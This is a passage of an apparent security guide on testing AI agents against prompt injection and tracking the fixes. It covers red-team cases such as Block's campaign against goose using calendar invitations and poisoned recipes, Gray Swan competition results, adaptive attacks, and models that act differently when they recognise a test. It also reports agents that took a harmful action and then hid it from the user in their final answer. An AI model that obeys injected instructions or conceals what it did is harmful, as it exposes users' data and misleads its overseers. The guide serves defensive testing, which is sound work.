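ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, built an exercise in a similar way for the AI Action Summit in February 2025. Its facilitator-only briefing, *AI & Cyber* (2025), describes a scenario in which researchers have publicly disclosed a flaw in a widely used office assistant. Attackers exploit the flaw through prompt injection to steal confidential data from a fictional financial company. A state-backed attacker has already broken into the assistant's supplier and poisoned another of its models, which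 an airport uses for video surveillance. The players start unaware of this break-in, as a real company would be, and eventually face a false alarm that empties the airport.

The plumbing firm can manage with something smaller. Its walkthrough has found that a stranger's email can stay in the archive, come back in a later search and, if the model obeys it, cause the assistant to send out another customer's details. The facilitator writes a few updates in advance, which exercise planners call injects:

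| Time | Update | Question for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | A customer phones to ask why a stranger has her alarm code | Who takes charge, and who calls her back? |
| 2:20 | The assistant has sent forty replies since Friday | Can anyone see what the model had read before it wrote each one? |
| 2:45 | The supplier can turn off everything, including bookings, or only the search of old mail | Who decides, and how quickly can the supplier do it? |
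| 3:10 | A regular customer reports that its own assistant is now sending out the same text | Who warns the other customers? |

Meghnagi and colleagues explain why these questions are harder to answer for an agent than for an ordinary computer. At least four groups could be responsible for an AI incident (the security team, the AI platform team, the application's owner, and the privacy or legal office), and if they haven't agreed on who leads, there may be no response. To reconstruct events, the firm needs records of the prompts, answers, tool calls and searches, and of the user behind each one. The attack may not work a second time, so investigators have to rely on those records more than on repeating it. They need to know what the assistant could have reached as well as what it is known to have sent. If they ask another model to help analyse the hostile email, its own safeguards may make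 it refuse.

The answers can send the firm back to the design. If the supplier can't turn off the mail search separately, the firm has found a missing control that it didn't notice in the morning. If the supplier's engineer says it takes two minutes, the firm could check this with what Grance and colleagues call a functional exercise, in which people carry out their duties in a simulated environment. The engineer would turn off the search on a test copy while somebody timed it.

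## Testing the conclusions on the running system

A walkthrough gives the team a verdict on every step, and some of those verdicts will be wrong. A few hours of checks on a test copy of the system can catch many of the mistakes. Most of these checks don't require an attack, and only some verdicts justify a live replay of the published one.

### Which verdicts to test, and how

The best test of a "blocked" verdict leaves the model out. The team assumes an attacker has already fooled the model, and an engineer makes the request the fooled model would make. Suppose the plumbing firm's supplier has added code that lets the assistant email only addresses in the customer records. The engineer tells the mail tool on the test copy to send a message to an address that isn't in the records. If the message goes out, the rule doesn't work, however hard the model is to fool. If the tool refuses, the firm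 has good evidence that the rule works, because code usually treats the same request the same way until someone changes the code or its settings.

An attack calls for a live replay when its verdict is "blocked only by the model's judgement". The team has to repeat the replay many times, since the same model may ignore a message one time and obey it the next.

| Verdict on paper | What to do | What a success means | What a failure means |
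|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Have an engineer make the forbidden request directly | The control doesn't work as described, and the step is possible | The control works with these settings |
| Blocked only by the model's judgement | Replay the published attack many times | An attacker can fool this model, so the rest of the design has to limit the damage | This text rarely works on this version. The verdict stays the same |
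| Unknown | Look for the setting, the log or the person who knows | The step is possible | Very little until the team knows what stopped the attack |
| Possible | Usually go straight to the fix. Replay if someone doubts the finding, or to see whether anyone notices the attack | The doubter has a log to look at | The team has missed something and should find out what |

A successful attack shows more than a failed one. If the attack works even once, all its preconditions held at the same time on that version of the system. A failure may be due to a control, but it may also be due to a typing mistake or luck.

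The test copy needs a fake mailbox, accounts with no access to anything real, and outgoing connections that end at a machine the team controls. If a supplier hosts the agent, the team also needs the supplier's written permission. The team uses the attack exactly as published. If the attack text refers to a tool the firm's agent doesn't have, the replay will fail for that reason alone, and the team should record the result as "not tested". Adapting the attack to the firm's own product is red teaming, which the firm should leave to people with the skills and authority to do it.

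For each run, someone records the model's exact version and settings, the tools connected to it, everything the model received, and what it did.

### The same flaws on two frameworks

Builders sometimes dismiss a published attack because the attacked agent used a different framework, the ready-made software on which developers build an agent. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested whether the framework matters. It built the same investment assistant with two open-source frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, using the same instructions, language models and tools. One agent talked to the customer and passed work to two others. The news agent searched the web and read pages. The stock agent looked up prices, bought and sold shares through a database, and ran code to draw charts.

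Unit 42 ran nine attack scenarios on both. Three revealed how the assistant worked, including the agents' instructions and the descriptions of their tools. In another, a hostile web page made the assistant send a user's conversation to an outside server. The other five depended on ordinary weaknesses in the tools and their surroundings:

| Outcome | What made it possible | Defence |
|---|---|---|
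| The assistant opened a private server on the company's network | The web reader would fetch any address | Check each address before fetching it |
| A user obtained credentials from files | Someone had shared a folder containing them with the environment that ran the code | Share as little as possible with that environment |
| A user obtained the cloud account's access token | Code could reach the cloud provider's internal service | Block that connection |
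| A user read the whole table of transactions | The database tool was open to SQL injection | Validate the tool's input |
| A user read someone else's transaction | The tool didn't check whose transaction it was | Scan the tool for such flaws and add the check |

Unit 42 concluded that most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, configuration and tools, and that neither framework was vulnerable. The same people built both versions with the same tools, so a flaw in the database tool was bound to appear in both. The test still gives reviewers grounds to reject "we use a different framework" as a reason for marking a step "blocked". Unit 42 also wrote that the risks aren't specific to any model. This comparison can't establish that, because both versions used the same models. The company sells products that defend against such attacks, and it gave no success rates.

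In the case involving someone else's transaction, the user asked for the transaction by its number, so the request contained nothing hostile for a filter or a model to recognise. Replaying famous injection texts would never have found this flaw, but a tester can look for it in minutes without any attack text. At the plumbing firm, the tester could write to the test copy as one invented customer and ask about another customer's job.

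### When an attack fails for the wrong reasons

The payments company Block makes goose, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer. Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes Operation Pale Fire, in which the company's security staff tried to break into colleagues' laptops through goose.

The red team's first campaign used calendar invitations with instructions hidden in the event description. As in the ChatGPT case, employees didn't have to accept the invitations. If an employee asked goose about the day's appointments, the instructions were supposed to make it download and run an imitation of a common data-stealing program. The team sent about 50 invitations a day, and after about five days none had worked.

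Block offers several explanations. Employees could choose from many models, and a text tuned to one might not work on another. The same model could also respond differently from one run to the next. Employees had connected different tools and had different numbers of calendar events, so the context around the hidden text varied. The calendar connector also received a major update during the campaign, and the new version often fetched the wrong dates and missed the event.

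Nobody had designed any of these obstacles as a defence. Strangers could still write to the calendar, goose still read it, and goose could still run programs. Reviewers doing a walkthrough would have marked these steps "possible" or "blocked only by the model's judgement", but five days of live testing suggested that the attack didn't work. Anyone who fixed the date bug would have unknowingly removed one of the obstacles.

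For the second campaign, the red team used a different entry point. Users of goose can share "recipes", saved workflows that include instructions, and at the time the app didn't make those instructions easy to see. The app also put them in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and this gave them more influence over the model. The red team held a fake training session and persuaded colleagues to open a poisoned recipe. Several requests reached the red team's server, but the program never ran because of a typo in the red team's text.

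In the third campaign, the red team approached goose's developers through public channels and pretended to report a bug. An employee opened the recipe while investigating, and the program ran on the employee's laptop. Block's detection team spotted the unusual activity and isolated the laptop.

Block then changed its calendar settings so that events from unknown outsiders no longer appear until the employee responds to them. Goose now displays a recipe's instructions and strips out invisible characters. A tester can check each of these changes without having to fool a model.

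A team whose own replay fails should apply the lesson of the first two campaigns and record the earliest step that failed and why. If the plumbing firm's assistant missed a hostile email because its search returned only the ten newest messages, the team should record "search limit" as the cause and ask the supplier whether it plans to raise the limit. It would be wrong to record that the model resisted the attack, because the email never reached the model.

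Rehearsals can also mislead. The red team had practised with invitations sent within one organisation, where Google's limit on outside invitations doesn't apply, so the limit surprised them. A test copy may lack some of the live system's obstacles, as well as some of its weaknesses, such as an add-on that the office manager installed last month.

### Attacks that someone wrote for another model

A published attack has usually been tested against a different model from the one under review. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares attack success rates across models. It uses data from a public competition run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios where agents used tools, wrote code or operated a screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action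 and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers then took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them against the 13 models and two others. Models that can't process images got a slightly smaller set. The results depended heavily on which model each attack had originally beaten:

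| Model that the attacks had beaten | Success against Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least half | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also concludes that attacks on robust models tend to work on weaker ones "but not the other way around". Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to beat a robust model, whereas simpler tricks are enough for a weak one.

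Before replaying an attack, the team should find out which model it originally beat. If that model was weaker than the team's own, a failed replay is almost no evidence about the team's design. A failure is better evidence if the original model was stronger, but even the 44 best attacks failed more than half the time on at least one other model.

Publicly available attacks may be the least informative. Gray Swan released 95 attack texts that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models in the competition. It responsibly gave the rest only to the developers concerned and to government institutes. A team that tries the public set on one of those closed models should therefore expect every attack to fail, even if the team's own design is poor.

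Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had originally worked on. On the Claude and GPT models, as on several of the weak ones, at least half of the attacks worked again, so up to half may have failed. If a team tries a published attack once on the affected product and it fails, the team can't conclude that the vendor has fixed the flaw.

The competition also suggests judging a replay by the list of tool calls and the test mailbox's "sent" folder, which are much better evidence than the assistant's replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In roughly half of those cases, its final answer also met the judges' criteria, which always included hiding what had happened, so a tester who reads only the replies would miss many successful attacks. These figures also mean that the headline rate of 8.5% leaves out many attempts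 in which the agent took the harmful action and then revealed it.

The percentages should be interpreted with care. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and Gray Swan had asked vendors to switch off their filters. Contestants often tried attacks that worked on one model against others, which may make transfer look easier than it is. The researchers also tested only 44 attacks, running each one once per model.

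The models are also old by now, since all 13 date from 2025. Of the attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models added for the reruns, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic has since moved on to Fable 5.2, which it released on November 9 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Gray Swan intends to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models. Many attacks from its earlier agent competition also worked on other models, and Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* puts the share at 15–50%. The direction of transfer will probably stay the same for longer than any of these numbers.

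### Attacks developed for the target

A real attacker isn't limited to existing attacks, and new ones can work much more often. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes its tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the previous October, on the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest of the benchmark's existing attacks worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this particular model, and the strongest worked 81% of the time.

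They developed the attacks on some of the benchmark's office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, so the 81% doesn't come from fitting the attacks to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's travel, banking and Slack environments, so an attacker might succeed without knowing much about the agent's environment.

The model is more than two years old, so readers shouldn't expect 81% from a current one. But a team that had tested Sonnet with only the existing attacks would have seen at least 89% of attempts fail, and might have felt fairly safe. Later research on such adaptive attacks also suggests that testing with only existing attacks can understate the risk.

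### How many runs are enough

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. The attempts can target different people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

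More often, the team has run the attack *n* times without a success and wants to know how high *p* could still be. A common approach finds the value of *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, this gives *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*.

| Runs, all failures | Rough upper bound on the success rate | Successes this would allow in 1,000 attempts |
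|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 150 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 |

An attack that works once in every seven or eight attempts could still fail in all twenty runs, which might take the plumbing firm an hour. The firm would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works 5% of the time.

The bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind. Willison (2026) discussed a live assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. By the formula, further attempts like those should succeed less than 0.05% of the time. Willison still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because the 6,000 failures don't rule out that someone with a more sophisticated approach could succeed.

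Independence between attempts is also a strong assumption. CAISI chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the formula would give 1 − 0.43²⁵, or almost 100%.

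The average rose less because the tasks weren't equally easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five tasks had success rates of 95%, 90%, 80%, 20% and 0%, for an average of 57%. After 25 independent attempts at each, the first four would almost certainly have succeeded and the fifth would not, so the average would be about 80%. The curve 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ flattens as *p* rises, so applying it to the average rate gives a higher result than applying it to each task and then averaging, unless all the rates are equal.

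Opus 4.5, a later model, showed the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks on it succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, so some of the situations Gray Swan tested were evidently much harder for attackers than others.

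A team should report results for each harmful outcome separately, because an average can hide a rare but disastrous one. CAISI found that running a malicious script had both a high success rate and severe consequences, while the theft of large amounts of data succeeded less often but would matter far more than a stray email. The team should also spread its runs over different environments. Thirty runs in each of ten invented mailboxes, some crowded and some nearly empty, come closer to what Block's red team encountered than three hundred runs in one mailbox, and the team can do this without changing the attack's wording.

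### Running replays automatically

Doing 300 runs by hand is tedious, so it helps to script them. MITRE has been working on ways to emulate attacks on AI systems, and Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance, best practices and a standard structure for the scripts. The first scenarios cover prompt injection against an organisation's own chatbot. MITRE wrote them as playbooks for Ansible, a widely used tool for setting up computers automatically, so a team can change the model and rerun the same scenario. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to publish the code on the ATLAS project's GitHub pages and connect it to Caldera, its existing program for automating attack emulation.

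These scenarios will be most useful to teams whose system resembles a company chatbot. A script for an agent that pays invoices has to check the payment system as well as the conversation, because the important question is what happens after the model follows the attacker's instructions. Scripts also make it easy to rerun tests after every change, as regression tests.

Testing with a different model is useful because a supplier may change the model without much notice. Even a change of settings can affect the result. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, 35% of the attacks worked on Kimi K2 with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and 30% worked on the version that reasons first.

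### Using the developers' own test results

A small firm can avoid much of this work by reading the model's system card, a document in which the developer reports test results. These results come from two kinds of test, fixed and adaptive. A fixed test uses a set list of attacks, as a benchmark does, and can overstate the resistance of a model that was trained against those attacks. In an adaptive test, people or programs adjust their attacks to the model they are testing.

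Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, covers external red teaming and particular uses, including coding, computer use and browsing. On an external benchmark of indirect prompt injections, Fable 5.1 resisted attacks better than any earlier Anthropic model. A classifier can block a request to Fable 5.1 and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers it. Anthropic's prompt injection tests allow for this. A firm that runs its own replay should check which model produced each answer, or it may credit Fable 5.1 with a refusal that came from Opus 4.8.

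OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the attacker plays the user, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the average success rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. The second figure is the relevant one for the plumbing firm, because its danger comes from strangers' emails. Neither figure is the probability of a breach in a real product, which also depends on what the agent can reach and how often anyone attacks it.

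The 3/*n* rule also helps when a published test found no successful attacks, as with Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a fair sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the true share of vulnerable situations could still be about 2.3%. The scenarios probably aren't a random sample, so that figure is only a guide.

Developers don't always report how much more often attacks succeed when the attacker persists. VentureBeat noted that the testing company Promptfoo's success rate in getting GPT-5.2 to break its rules rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when Promptfoo could continue over several turns of conversation, and that OpenAI's system card had no comparable figure. Before relying on a rate, a reader should check the number of attempts behind it and whether the developer's filters were on.

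Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the version of its newest model for approved users. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. These were audits of general behaviour rather than prompt injection tests, but they are a reason to fill a test mailbox with believable messages instead of obvious placeholders, such as three emails from "Test Customer". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that seeing no failures in its own alignment tests "does not establish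 reliability across settings".

A plumbing firm will learn more about a model's judgement from a recent system card than from twenty replays of its own, because the developer can put far more attempts and expertise into attacking the model than the firm can. But no system card covers the firm's mail tool, the supplier's control page or the two add-ons that the office manager installed, so if the firm has only one afternoon for testing, it should spend it on those.

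## Turning findings into tracked work

After the session and the tests, the plumbing firm has several pages of notes and agrees that something should be done, but nobody is assigned to do it. Findings easily get lost at this stage. If the supplier's engineer waits for a request from the office manager, who thinks the engineer took notes, the weakness may remain until another consultant finds it the next year. The firm can avoid this by turning each finding into a work item that one person has to close.

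### What a work item contains

A good item makes sense to someone who missed the meeting. It names the published attack, the step the design failed to stop, and the component that has to change. It also has a severity, a deadline and an owner. The owner should be one person rather than a department, because everyone in a department can assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

The proposed fix has to be specific. OpenClaw's *Contributing to the threat model*, a guide for security contributors, recommends "per-sender rate limiting of 10 messages/minute at the gateway" over "implement rate limiting". An engineer can build the first, and someone else can check it.

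Before work starts, the team should agree on what evidence is needed to close a finding, or it may accept whatever the engineer built. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a ten-phase procedure based on the MAESTRO layers, calls for reviewers to cite the files, functions and line numbers that implement a defence. If a supplier won't show its code, reviewers treat the defence as planned rather than implemented, unless the supplier or an outside auditor provides evidence. Seeing a test copy of the tool refuse a forbidden request is better evidence than a supplier's statement.

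The plumbing firm's item for the email that its assistant stores and later obeys might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | MAIL-03, opened 2 December 2026 |
| Source attack | ATLAS case AML.CS0024, July 2026 release |
| Failed step | While the assistant answers one customer, its search can bring back a stranger's old email. Verdict: possible. After that, only the model's judgement prevents it from obeying the email |
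| Evidence | A log from 24 November shows another customer's address and alarm code in the context |
| Affected components | Mail search, job lookup and the tool that sends replies |
| Severity | High. Anyone can email the firm, and one success could reveal an alarm code |
| Owner | Dana, the office manager. The supplier's engineer does the work |
| Deadline | Approval of every reply back on by 4 December. Permanent fix by 15 January 2027 |
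| Proposed fix | Code limits each search to the mail and jobs of the customer whose message the assistant is answering, and limits the reply to that customer's address |
| Proof of closure | On the test copy, the engineer asks the tools for another customer's mail and jobs, then tries to write to another address. The tools refuse all three requests while the consultant watches, and Dana keeps the log |
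| Reopen if | The supplier changes any of these tools, or gives the assistant another place to read from or write to |

The fix follows the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it reads. It stops the old email from reappearing while the assistant is helping somebody else, and it prevents the assistant from accessing other customers' details when it first answers the stranger. The item doesn't need to be reopened when the model changes, because the fix doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

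Two related problems each need their own item. An attacker might forge a customer's email address, and the assistant's saved "preferences" might carry hostile instructions from one task to another.

### OpenClaw's list after nine months

OpenClaw publishes its threat model, so outsiders can see what happened to the findings. OpenClaw's 4 February 2026 version, *MITRE ATLAS framework*, describes 22 threats, rates 13 of them by likelihood and impact, and makes ten recommendations. MITRE published its investigation of attacks on OpenClaw five days later. OpenClaw's November version, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, has the same 22 threats and rates the same 13.

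| Recommendation in February | Priority | Position in November |
|---|---|---|
| R-001: finish connecting VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service | Immediate | No longer on the list. The scanning works if the operator has supplied a key for the service |
| R-002: run skills in a sandbox | Immediate | Still listed |
| R-003: check output before sensitive actions | Immediate | Still listed |
| R-004: limit the rate of messages | Short-term | Still listed, now "per-sender" |
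| R-005: encrypt stored access tokens | Short-term | Still listed |
| R-006: improve the approval of commands | Short-term | Partly done |
| R-007: restrict the web addresses that the agent can fetch | Short-term | Still listed |
| R-008: verify senders' identities by cryptography where possible | Medium-term | Partly done |
| R-009: check that nobody has altered the configuration | Medium-term | Still listed |
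| R-010: sign updates and let users stay on one version | Medium-term | Still listed |

In nine months the project completed one recommendation, partly completed two and left seven on the list. Two of the seven were marked "immediate" in February and still are. Meanwhile, contributors made good progress on R-008, which was marked only "medium-term".

Sandboxing skills is probably much harder than it sounds, since it changes how every add-on runs. Microsoft similarly considers supply-chain defences difficult to add to a finished system and much easier to build in from the start. Neither version of the list gives any recommendation an owner or a date, so readers can't tell from it whether work is overdue, though the project may keep those details elsewhere. R-004 also began with the exact wording that OpenClaw's guide for contributors gives as its example of a vague request.

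The project did more work than the list shows. In February, the automatic checks on new skills covered names, summaries and file paths but not the code. By November they covered the code too, and a language model also reviewed each skill for risky behaviour.

R-008 has a better record of what changed than R-001. OpenClaw's *Initial access (AML.TA0004)* explains that the software now grades how well it knows a sender's identity, from "verified" down through "asserted" and "unverified" to "mutable", which covers identifiers that can change. It takes the weaker of the grades for the allowlist entry and the incoming message, and by default requires at least "asserted". The page also gives the numbers of the code changes and the remaining work, mostly getting more messaging services to supply verified identities. R-001 disappeared from the list, so a reader has to search the rest of the threat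 model to learn that the scanning exists and that it's off unless an operator has set it up.

### Threats that had no work item

Ten of the 22 threats had no recommendation in February's summary. By November, eleven had none, because R-001 had been the only recommendation that covered skills written to evade the checks. Some of these threats may not need a tracked item. For example, OpenClaw sees little risk in an attacker learning which tools the agent has.

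It's harder to see why there was no item for an attacker running commands on the user's computer. OpenClaw's *Impact (AML.TA0011)* rates the remaining risk critical because an attacker could reach the whole machine if the user has turned the sandbox off. R-006 would help, but the summary doesn't connect it to this threat. OpenClaw describes running without a sandbox as the operator's deliberate choice. That is reasonable for a project that gives its software away, but an operator who copied the settings from a forum may not realize they made that choice.

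The omission most relevant to the plumbing firm concerns an agent that sends private data in a message. OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)* recommends asking the user to confirm every new recipient. That advice has been in the threat's entry since February, but it was never given a number in the summary. A team can check for the same mistake by comparing the number of findings in its notes with the number that have a tracked item.

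### Ratings and scope

All 13 ratings in the table of likelihood and impact are the same in both versions, but ratings in the separate entries changed. OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* lowers the rating for the remaining risk of malicious skills from critical to high, and OpenClaw's *Defense evasion (AML.TA0007)* lowers the rating for the risk that a skill evades the checks from high to medium.

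The project stopped assigning a single risk level to each type of prompt injection. In February, it rated the remaining risk as critical for direct injection and high for indirect injection. By September, OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* called both risks "model-tier dependent". For direct injection, it gave success rates in the low single digits for ordinary attacks on the recommended models, and above 80% for attackers who adapt to the defences. This is more informative than "critical", but each operator now has to work out the risk for their own model.

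The old ratings could still be right if they describe the risk before any defence. OpenClaw doesn't specify whether they do, so a reader can't tell whether someone reconsidered them or forgot them. A work item should specify whether its severity measures the risk before or after defences.

The scope narrowed between the two versions. The February version excluded nothing explicitly. The November version covers the same components but refers readers to a separate security policy for reports that the project doesn't treat as vulnerabilities. These include exposure to the public internet and prompt injection that doesn't also get past another boundary. Both problems remain in the threat model, where direct prompt injection has the highest priority.

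A company that runs the software and finds its own control page exposed, as in the first attack that MITRE investigated, can't expect the project's maintainers to fix it, so someone inside the company needs to own the item.

### Setting the severity

Combining likelihood and impact is the simplest way to set severity, but people do it inconsistently. OpenClaw gives both credential theft by a skill and unauthorised command execution a medium likelihood and critical impact, yet rates the first as critical and the second as high. The project's own definitions could easily support the opposite ratings, because "critical" includes full compromise of a system, and medium likelihood with critical impact is "high". Two other threats both have a high likelihood and medium impact, but one is rated high and the other medium.

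*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more orderly way to estimate impact and likelihood, and uses an OpenClaw deployment as its case study. The method first assesses how bad it would be to lose each asset, then uses attack trees to estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed. If a team does this, everyone who scores a finding about customer records starts from the same impact estimate.

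A severity rating also depends on how the scorer imagines the attack. In OpenClaw's threat model, the remaining risk from tampering with the agent's configuration is medium, because the attacker needs local access. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), a security advisory from May, rates a flaw that let the agent change its own configuration as high. Only the owner could use that function, but the agent acts for the owner, and OpenClaw's security model doesn't treat the agent as trusted. An attacker who steers the agent remotely wouldn't need local access. The developers fixed this flaw by rejecting all but a few kinds of change, but the threat model still lists only file permissions as a defence against tampering.

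Other methods use more detailed rules. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is the usual way to score software flaws from 0 to 10. When a flaw's damage stays within one component, version 3.1 adds its exploitability and impact scores and rounds up. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for agent features such as autonomy, tools and memory. Under Microsoft's severity classification for AI flaws, a prompt injection that exposes another user's data is critical if nobody has to click on anything, and one level lower if somebody does.

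These methods can disagree about MAIL-03:

| Method | Severity of MAIL-03 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and impact, with OpenClaw's definitions | Medium or high | Whether the team thinks success is unlikely or fairly likely |
| CVSS 3.1, counting only the loss of private data | 7.5 (high) or 5.9 (medium) | Whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control |
| OWASP's AI scoring | The CVSS score, adjusted | How much weight the scorer gives to an assistant that stores mail and replies unsupervised |
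| Microsoft's classification | Critical | The attack exposes another customer's data and needs no click |

The CVSS scores differ on whether the attack needs special conditions. If it is easy to repeat, the sum is 3.89 + 3.60 = 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5. If it needs special conditions, the sum is 2.22 + 3.60 = 5.82, which rounds up to 5.9. One scorer might count the model's inconsistency as a special condition, since the attacker can't control whether it follows the instructions. Another might reply that the attacker can send more emails. The second argument seems stronger for a firm that answers every message.

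The firm needs a method that puts its own items in a sensible order, and a sentence explaining each rating so that the next person can challenge it. The ratings don't have to match the true severity, if there is one. CVSS is handy when the supplier uses it too.

### Deadlines and improvement plans

The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* sets deadlines by severity. Critical threats without a defence should have one within 30 days, high ones within 30 to 90 days, and medium ones within 90 to 180 days. Disagreement over whether MAIL-03 is medium, high or critical could therefore move its deadline by up to five months. Switching approvals back on in the first week makes the longer wait easier to justify, although people who approve forty replies a day will soon stop reading them.

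The procedure also has a formula for ranking fixes:

priority = (severity × likelihood × implementation gap) ÷ cost

Suppose a team numbers each level from one upwards and gives two threats a likelihood of 3 and an implementation gap of 1, meaning nothing is in place yet. A critical threat with a high-effort fix scores 4 × 3 × 1 ÷ 3 = 4, while a medium threat with a low-effort fix scores 2 × 3 × 1 ÷ 1 = 6 and goes first. This ranking conflicts with the procedure's own rule that severe threats with no defence get top priority. A team that always follows the formula could spend years on low-effort fixes before building its sandbox. It's safer to set deadlines by severity and use the formula only to order items with similar deadlines.

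Two older kinds of document are useful models for tracking the work. After an exercise, US emergency planners write an after-action report on what happened and an improvement plan that lists each corrective action, the organisation responsible, and the start and completion dates. A firm that continued its walkthrough into a response exercise can put the results of both in one plan. Tasks such as finding out whether the supplier can switch off the mail search separately need an owner just as much as code changes do.

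US government agencies track security weaknesses in a plan of action and milestones. Each entry records the weakness, who found it, who is responsible, the money or staff needed, the scheduled completion date and the intermediate steps. If the work falls behind schedule, the agency traditionally keeps the original date and records the change beside it. Readers can then see how often an item has been delayed, which they couldn't do if each new date overwrote the last one in a spreadsheet.

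For MAIL-03, the steps might be turning on approvals by 4 December, installing the new search on the test copy by 18 December, and installing it on the live system by 15 January. If the first two dates pass without news, Dana can find out before mid-January that the supplier never started.

### How many findings get fixed

Two small counts from OpenClaw differ widely. The project completed one of ten recommendations in nine months, according to its own list. But in *Add credential, supply chain, and TOCTOU threat entries from security audit*, the auditor thebenignhacker reported that the project had already fixed six of the eight problems in a review of its code. One was a critical flaw through which the gateway leaked credentials.

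The auditor counted fixes to their own findings and may have left some findings out. But anyone can inspect the change behind each reported fix, so the number is fairly easy to check. The two counts probably differ because the fixes involve different kinds of work. It is obvious where to fix a leak in one file, but a sandbox for every skill requires a new design. Walkthroughs mostly produce findings that require new designs, so a team's own fix rate will probably be closer to that of OpenClaw's list than to the audit's. Both counts come from one very visible project with many contributors, and a private company could do better or worse.

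The auditor also proposed adding the eight problems to the threat model. November's version has the same 22 threats as February's, so the project hadn't added them. The code was safer, but someone reading the threat model wouldn't learn about the problems or that a later change could bring them back.

A firm can track how many of the items due each quarter closed on time with the agreed proof. It should count accepted risks separately, because otherwise the quickest way to improve the figure will be to accept every risk.

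### Weaknesses with no complete fix

Some tracked items can't be closed because nobody knows how to remove the weakness. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre put prompt injection in this group in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published on 8 December 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that the centre advises reducing the risk and impact, and recognising that no product or appliance will remove all of the risk. According to SecurityBrief UK, this includes controlling which internal systems the AI can reach and which actions it can trigger.

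Models have improved since then, and OpenClaw now advises users to treat model choice as the first and cheapest layer of defence. It still recommends hard limits, such as sandboxing and tool restrictions, for "anything whose blast radius you would not accept on a bad day". A small firm can use this as a practical test. The owner could probably accept a stranger talking the assistant into a silly reply, but not the assistant sending out alarm codes, so the software needs a hard limit that prevents it.

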